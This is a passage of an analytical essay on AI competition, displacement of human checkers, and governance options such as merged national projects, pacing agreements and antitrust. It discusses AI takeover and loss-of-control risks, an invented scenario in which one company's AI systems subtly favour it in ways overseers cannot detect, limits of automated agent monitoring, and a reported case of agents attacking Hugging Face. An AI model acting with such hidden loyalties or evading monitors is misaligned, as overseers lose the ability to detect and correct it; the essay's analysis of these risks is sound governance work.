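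Even if displacement is certain, a slow pace is valuable because it gives voters more elections in which to change tax, property and labour laws while governments still need their money and cooperation. Voters would have several elections if displacement took thirty years, but perhaps two if it took eight.

### Power for a few people or for nobody

Another objection is that although most people could lose their influence, some probably would not. If AI obeys its owners, the people who own the companies and command the robot army would still have power. They can see what is happening, and they wouldn't want to starve or fill the planet with useless factories. On this view, automation would probably lead to an oligarchy or a dictatorship, and "gradual disempowerment" is a misleading name for that outcome.

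This seems right about the early stages. When an insurer dismisses its checkers, the savings go to shareholders, and when a president replaces soldiers with robots, he gains power. Nobody is in control only if the owners lose control too, either because the AI stops obeying them or because using their authority would put them at too great a disadvantage. The chief executive in the earlier example could order her AI to slow down, but she might then lose the company. Similarly, a president who refused to automate the army could lose the next war.

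Whether such people are really in power depends on how much they would lose by refusing. If there were only three or four of them, they could probably agree to slow down together and so escape the pressure to compete. Ten thousand owners in fifty countries would find it much harder to agree. Somebody is therefore more likely to remain in charge if fewer people hold power, though that would do little to help everyone else.

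Losing power to a few people and losing it to competition may feel much the same to a person with no shares and no political office, but they call for different remedies. Wider ownership and stronger courts can help take power back from a few people. But if competition leaves nobody free to slow down, giving everyone an equal share would only create more owners who are afraid to slow down first.

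### What a monopolist would do

Even without competition, there are reasons to replace people. A monopoly insurer would save the same $1.50 a claim by dismissing its checkers, and it wouldn't have to pass any of that on to customers. A dictator with no foreign enemies might still prefer AI officials because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, AI doesn't take bribes, build up its own power or object on moral grounds.

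Unlike a competitor, a monopolist can keep its human checkers without losing customers, though it earns less. A monopolist that valued human judgment could keep them indefinitely, and a lazy one might keep them for years out of habit. Competition therefore makes displacement faster and harder to refuse, but removing competition would leave the decision to whoever held the monopoly, who would still have a financial reason to choose the machines.

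Competition can also help people as long as the competitors still need them. Employers that need workers bid up wages, parties that need votes make promises, and states that needed soldiers granted rights. A monopolist has less reason to make such offers. Competition starts to harm people only when a competitor can do better without them, and this will happen at different times in different kinds of work. Insurers, for example, might still compete to hire good managers years after dismissing their last claims checkers.

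## What the data show about displacement so far

If competition is pushing people out, they should be losing roles to AI, and losing them faster where their employers have stronger rivals. Researchers now have some good evidence on whether people are losing roles to AI, but very little on whether stronger competition speeds up the losses. A fall in hiring or human checking does not show that competition caused it, because even a monopoly insurer would save money by dismissing its claims checkers.

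### Who checks the code

Software developers check each other's work, much as a claims checker does. A developer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before the change is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

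He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, with developers at the same company whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, the gain was about 46% on their preferred estimate. Output per active developer doubled, but that figure includes the effects of company-wide changes. Because the developers chose when to adopt AI and other statistical methods give smaller effects, it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

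| | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by any person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes, but the number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. This resembles Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment on a small scale, since the reviewers did more work but checked a smaller share of what went into the product. Near the end of the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

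The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so the company had little obvious reason to reverse course. But that measure misses security holes and hard-to-maintain code, and it would almost certainly miss a hidden loyalty.

People here lost part of their role, but there is no sign that they lost their jobs. Total volume grew faster than volume per developer, which implies that the number of people contributing code rose by about half. Managers had the largest percentage gain in output, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute more.

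The study can't show whether competition was the cause. The executive may have feared a rival or simply believed in the tools. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit, not an industry average.

### More code but few more products

A company that automates its work gains an advantage over competitors only if customers get something better or cheaper. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such gains among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

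Three generations of AI coding tools, ending with agents that work alone, together increased developers' commits (saved changes to code) by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not.

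An earlier paper, *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much an employer gains from it.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the weak effect on releases to the steps that people still perform, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, where code and human review matter equally and both start at 1,

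output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review would double output.

People are still essential to the finished product, but because human review now limits output, employers have a strong reason to automate it, as He and colleagues' company had begun to do. People will keep their place in the process if AI can't review well, and a company that removes them will get worse software. If AI can review well, review will be the most valuable human step to eliminate.

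The modest rise in releases so far gives little support to the idea that automated companies are outgrowing the rest, but Demirer and colleagues measured developers, not company growth.

### Research that Claude leads

AI companies are better placed than most to automate their own work, and they have close rivals. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, puts the starting point at 1% in March.

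The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. That is a reason for caution, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Anthropic's earlier evidence on research automation included a survey on model use, which METR (2026) criticised in a review of the company's February risk report for its sample size, framing and level of detail. METR also noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.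 Work records reduce the dependence on people's impressions, but outsiders still can't check the ratings.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not mean that a quarter of Anthropic's researchers are no longer needed. A researcher who used to run one experiment might now supervise ten, losing some tasks but perhaps gaining influence over the results, provided they actually supervise the experiments.

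People could inspect only a little of the agents' activity for themselves, according to Anthropic's monitoring figures. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. One automated system checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. People also supervise the agents' tasks, but AI now decides which records most need a person's attention.

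The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code, which is the same bottleneck He and colleagues found. Competition with OpenAI gives Anthropic a reason to spend less time on review.

Anthropic would have reasons to automate even without that race. It sells Claude to programmers, so its own heavy use of the model helps it improve and advertise the product. To separate these motives, researchers would need similar records from a developer with a long lead, or from the same developer before and after a rival caught up.

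### Fewer jobs for young workers

AI has not yet caused a visible collapse in employment across the wider economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 million to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, those where a language model could help with the most tasks, it rose by about 4%.

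Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers were hiring fewer newcomers into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate. The drop in hiring fits Kulveit and colleagues' warning that companies may stop training people for work they expect to automate, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask employers for their reasons. If the drop continues, there could eventually be too few experienced people to check what AI does.

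Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mainly used it to help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is contributing to the decline, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. In the sample with the longest history, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduced it from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimates would be more accurate if pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, and the larger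 ones if AI is best at replacing the formal knowledge that graduates learn.

Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 points early in the pandemic and then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its old level around the time ChatGPT appeared, so the earlier boom doesn't explain the other 17.

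In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler proposed remote work as an explanation for falling employment among junior workers in jobs exposed to AI. Managers may find it harder to train newcomers they rarely meet, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and falling employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data, the link remained. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the two groups' data and definitions of a junior worker differ too much to say how much it explains.

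The 19% also may not apply to the whole country. A large Census Bureau survey found a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services and disagreed most in education, health and public administration.

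The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. Most firms were therefore staying in business without AI, which suggests that competition is not yet forcing most of them to adopt it. But the share counts a barber's shop and a national bank equally, so it may understate the effect on workers.

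### How to tell competition from cheaper machines

None of these studies compares employers that have many rivals with employers that have few. Competition could also displace workers when new companies start with almost no junior staff and take customers from older ones. The payroll data are not well suited to detecting this, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly followed firms that stayed in the sample throughout, and few of those firms had under ten employees. Their results were similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers may not include enough start-ups to show the effect.

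The ADP records include each firm's industry, which would allow a first test of competition's role. Suppose employment of young people in exposed jobs fell by 20% in industries with many competitors and by 19% in industries with one dominant firm. Cheaper AI would then explain nearly all of the fall, because employers were replacing people whether or not they faced many competitors. If the figures were 20% and 5%, competition would be a much more likely cause.

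Even the second result would leave some doubt, because industries with many competitors may also have lower profits, more office work or younger companies. A dominant firm might also adopt AI sooner because it can afford to, which would hide the effect of competition. Researchers could get better evidence by following one market before and after a new rival enters or two competitors merge. If competition drives displacement, companies should cut staff or human checks faster after the new rival arrives and more slowly after the merger.

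The order of events would also help show whether competition reduced human review. The company has monthly records of how many changes people reviewed. If the share reviewed fell soon after a rival began releasing software faster, and similar companies without such a rival kept their reviewers, that would be strong evidence that competition caused the drop. The theory also predicts that a company that keeps its reviewers will lose customers to one that doesn't. The evidence would count against the theory if companies that kept people involved in decisions grew as fast as those that didn't, or if companies that brought reviewers back after costly mistakes lost no business.

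None of these studies measures who makes the decisions in ministries or armies. Governments need a separate test because a ministry doesn't lose customers when it is slow. Procurement and staffing records could show whether countries with hostile neighbours remove human approval from military systems sooner than countries with similar wealth and technology but no such threat. If the safer countries removed it just as quickly, lower costs or political convenience would explain this better than foreign rivalry.

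## Whether one AI project would be safer than several

If competition makes developers hurry and employers replace people, a government could try to end it by merging the competitors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes growing support in American politics for a single national project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as a skilled person. The commission wanted to beat China rather than make AI safer, but a merger could have some safety benefits.

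### What one project could do

A developer without rivals could spend six months testing an AI system, or keep people checking the system's decisions, without losing customers. In Gan's model, the risk of disaster is therefore far lower with one company than with two. Bostrom thought only a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could stop competition from selecting against what people value.

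Merging several AI projects into one would also leave fewer models to protect from theft. Suppose thieves have an independent 10% chance each year of stealing the model from each project. With three projects, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). With one project, it is 10% if the thieves try no harder than before. But thieves who had divided their efforts among three projects might concentrate on the one that remains, and if that raised their chance of success above 27%, the merger would make theft more likely.

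### What would be missing

Under a single project, no outsider would have an equally strong model to examine or take over the project's work. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) illustrates the danger with an invented scenario. The United States fears that China will overtake it and puts all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex, gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. These subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect. The other six members could outvote Apex, but they rely on its systems to judge when they should.

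*Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that merging AI projects would move the contest for power inside one organisation, where ruthless people often win. The merged project would also be a single point of failure. A serious flaw in its model could affect everyone who used it, and anyone who wanted to steal from or blackmail the world's strongest AI developer would have an obvious target.

The people in charge of a single project might also build their values permanently into the systems that run everything else. Some people see this as an advantage, because an American project could spread Enlightenment values before China catches up. But if the United States had locked in its values in 1800, when it also admired the Enlightenment, it might have made slavery permanent.

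The post adds that centralised rule has often led to totalitarianism and genocide, while divided power has proved more resilient. This history is a good reason for caution, but it includes no true singleton, since even the worst dictatorships had foreign rivals.

### Forethought's analysis

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought presented as a rough research note, examines what would change if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects.

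Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce the race between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams within one project can also compete and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Rivals also sometimes make one another safer by looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to appear responsible.

Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead, and the merged project could later use some of that lead to work on safety. But a larger organisation might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. American leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

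Forethought expects a merged project to be harder to steal from, partly because it would have the government's best protection. But China would probably try to steal from it sooner and with more effort, so the merger might do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones.

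A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have more resources than any of the separate companies, closer ties to the president, and no competitor to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models. A government could make it license them to many companies and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because companies with rivals have to sell good models to survive, and a single project might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

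Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought says this guess could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation fails to slow the companies, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if someone designs effective checks on that power.

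The guess also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10% and cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter. If the chance of a takeover was 8%, the merger lowers it by 2 percentage points, which is less than the 5 points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the chance was 40%, the merger lowers it by 10 points and looks worthwhile. People who agree about a merger's effects may therefore disagree about whether to have one because they estimate the risk of a takeover differently.

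Some people expect AI projects to merge eventually because training will become too expensive for several developers, so they want a well-designed merger soon. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. This is too simple because competition also lowers prices. If training costs $100 billion and a monopolist would earn $250 billion, two projects could earn $125 billion each if total revenue stayed the same. But if competition reduced total revenue to $180 billion, they could earn only $90 billion each, less than the cost of training. Competition law and government contracts could still sustain a second project, so a merger is not inevitable.

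### A company the whole world can invest in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes something between a national project and an ordinary private company. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. If there were only one company, the government might also help it buy its competitors or keep advanced chips from them. The version with several companies is close to the present market. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

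Foreign investment is meant to give rival countries a stake in the project's success. If China could own up to 20% of an American AGI company, it would share in the profits and have some votes, so it might feel less need to race or sabotage the project. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a reason to resist a president who tried to take over the company. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries digital keys to the company's data centres, so that the data centres would stop working if enough of them withheld approval. This would put an outside check on a single project, but it would also let foreign governments shut down services that Americans relied on.

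Bostrom argues that his plan would spread the benefits more widely than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For an American national project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

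Both figures show extreme inequality, and sharing profits is different from sharing control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares carry 1,000. If insiders held special shares making up 1% of the total and everyone else held ordinary ones, the insiders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But shareholders with plenty of votes would still struggle to detect a hidden loyalty, and Bostrom expects that in a very fast acceleration much would depend on who held key positions. He says he is offering the plan for comparison and is not highly convinced of it.

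Shared ownership does not necessarily end competition between states. Intelsat had many member countries, but the Soviet Union and its allies built a competing satellite system called Intersputnik. Bostrom thinks the United States and China are currently very unlikely to close their own projects in favour of a joint one.

### One project per country

If the United States merged its AI developers and China did the same, each country would have one project and one main rival. The competitors would then be countries with armies, and no court could enforce an agreement between them.

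Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so it could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China letting the lead grow without attacking, and then either accepting American safety rules or being overthrown with tolerable losses. It also depends on an American government that would use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has made global dominance in AI its goal.

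Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. If China didn't understand the stakes, it might not attack, but the United States would also have no reason to race. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would need enormous data centres. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

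Soviet spies obtained important information from the original Manhattan Project, yet its secrecy kept Vice President Harry Truman from learning that it existed until President Roosevelt died. A secret AGI project could similarly avoid democratic control and still be infiltrated by foreign spies.

An American victory could also be dangerous. A system could overpower every army and every other AI only if its capability rose very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the system did obey its operators, those few people would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, and they could destroy the democracy that the victory was supposed to protect.

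War is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that sabotage might not work, and that nuclear powers would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres. But they add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each does best to match the other, like Fudenberg and Koh's firms at intermediate levels of risk. On the reading of their example that fits this argument, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, a country should hold back when

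10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If a country that holds back alone gets −20 instead of 0, it needs to be about 72% sure that the other will hold back too. The higher figure may be more realistic, since Katzke and Futerman assume that governments see being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. In their example of trust failing, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it waits. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

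A national project could also start a race that isn't yet happening. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the United States were in such a race. If the United States nevertheless merged its AI companies to win, China might feel forced to respond.

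Countries that don't trust each other can still share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries can likewise share alignment methods, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI.

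### Comparing the three arrangements

In this table, "evidence" means someone has observed what the claim describes, "model" means the claim follows from mathematical assumptions, and "judgement" means it rests on argument.

| Danger | One project | Two or three developers | Many developers with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Judgement: highest risk, because no outsider has AI strong enough to resist | Judgement: lower, if rivals can replace a disloyal supplier and don't make a deal with it | Judgement: lower still while open models are only months behind, but not if a leader pulls far ahead |
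| Loss of control | Model: 6% in Gan's example | Model: 53% for two and 75% for three, but much lower if they can agree to slow down | Model: 81% for four or five, without counting open weights, which nobody can recall |
| Misuse | Judgement: few outsiders get dangerous tools, but nobody can stop the insiders | Evidence: Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before its public release | Evidence: open models have matched the hacking skills of closed ones four to seven months later |
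| Human obsolescence | Judgement: the project can afford to keep people, but saves money by replacing them | Judgement: rivals press one another to replace people, but are few enough to agree on limits | Judgement: the pressure is strongest, and there are too many owners to agree |

The 6% figure applies only if the developer has no rival anywhere. Suppose three American companies compete with one Chinese company of equal strength. If the American companies merge, four competitors become two, and the risk in Gan's model falls from 81% to 53%. That is a large improvement if states behave like the companies in the model, but the risk is still far above 6%. Americans would also lose every domestic developer that could check the merged project, so they would face a monopoly's concentration of power as well as the dangers of a race.

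## Rules that keep several developers but slow the race

Some proposals would slow the race while keeping the rivals that a merger would remove, either by limiting their speed or by making a lead worth less. In Gan's model, three companies under a common rule are about as safe as one, so a country could in principle keep its three suppliers and avoid most of the danger. But the companies would have to accept the rule and prove that they obey it, and they might also use their talks to stop competing on price.

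### Pacing by agreement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave an early count of the signatures, and Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

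Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes at length:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
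3. Democratic governments try to extend the arrangement to authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

Only the first step produced firm commitments. Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then said that research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would give the companies exclusive access to the strongest models.

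Evaluators let each company see whether its rivals are keeping an agreement, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They don't reduce what a company gains by speeding up, so they are much more useful if an agreement follows.

The evaluators also need power, independence and access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can only report what it finds. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, and that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.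 On access, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their trade secrets.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests, with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

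The 90-day wait is the most interesting of the five because it would slow a fast race more than a slow one. If a company takes four months to build each successor, the wait makes each round last about seven months. If AI has cut the work to one month, the wait makes each round four times as long. The wait would also help preserve the balance between companies. If each round took a week, a leader three months ahead could improve its model about a dozen times before its rival began, but with the wait it could not finish even one round.

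A company could weaken the rule by having its previous model continue the research during the wait, or break it by secretly consulting the new one. Evaluators would need records of every use of the new model, including by the company's own researchers. The rule also wouldn't slow a foreign developer that ignored it.

Governments have shown little interest in a joint slowdown. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China, which gave the newspaper some reason to say so. Some American lawmakers think he asks for too little, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to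 control.

### Safety measure or cartel

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow says he thinks the companies fear competition more than their products. Like Naam, he starts from the fact that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. Naam sees this as protection against monopoly, but Doctorow thinks it traps the companies, because as soon as one has paid for a new model, a rival releases a better one and the customers leave.

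The companies could agree to stop competing, but competition law forbids that, and cheap Chinese open-weight models would take some of their customers anyway. Doctorow suspects that fear of superintelligence could lead the government to permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out.

The motive is plausible, especially for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. But a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, and some supporters of pacing have no such stake in it. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Support from the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence, since many presumably own shares in their companies.

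A limit on research also differs from an ordinary cartel, which makes money by selling less at a higher price. Gan points out that a common limit on research would free computing power for customers, who could get more service from models of a given ability. But they would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would gain overall. Doctorow's objection still partly holds, because the companies would save a lot of money on research even if they kept competing on price.

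Whom a rule protects depends on its details. A limit that applies only to the strongest models lets smaller companies catch up, which a leading company would want a cartel to prevent. Requiring expensive paperwork from every developer would favour the incumbents, who already have the staff to do it. A limit with a published trigger and end date would be harder to abuse than a private promise to go slowly.

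### What competition law allows

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, depending on its design.

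| Design | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court could condemn the promise without hearing the safety argument |

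A pause needs firm commitments, ways to detect cheating and consequences for it. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors, so the law discourages the arrangements most likely to work.

A court might hear a safety argument and still reject it. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe for people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

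The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt in the Senate to create one. There is no sign that anyone has granted an exemption. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

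Much of the opposition comes from current and former antitrust enforcers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies may already collaborate legitimately on safety. The two agencies' 2014 guidance lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks, and developers could probably share warnings about dangerous model behaviour in a similar way. But the guidance doesn't necessarily cover an agreement about when to train or release a model, which pacing requires.

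Legislation would avoid most of this problem. Felstead argues that if a law required every leading developer to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Elected lawmakers would also set the terms in public, which partly answers Doctorow. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new agency to handle both safety tests and competition, so the same officials would see whether a safety rule was shutting out newcomers.

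Ramzanali and Lenhart also show why a law would be better than informal pressure. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after private negotiations. The government can evidently act fast, but a president who can block and restore a supplier's models without a public process could also punish a supplier that refuses to serve him.

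### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* says the 308-word accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. It argues that the leading developers already did all four things, and that if Congress turned the list into law, the cost would fall mainly on their smaller competitors.

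Gan used the model of racing companies to estimate what the accord could achieve. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company has as much reason to hurry as before. The accord's audits might push companies to do more safety work, so Gan compared the effect of this with that of limiting the share of computing power that goes to research.

| Arrangement for three companies in Gan's model | Risk of disaster |
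|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond as they like | 57% |
| All spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, with no speed limit | 54% |
| A common limit delays the finish by no more than a year | 47% |
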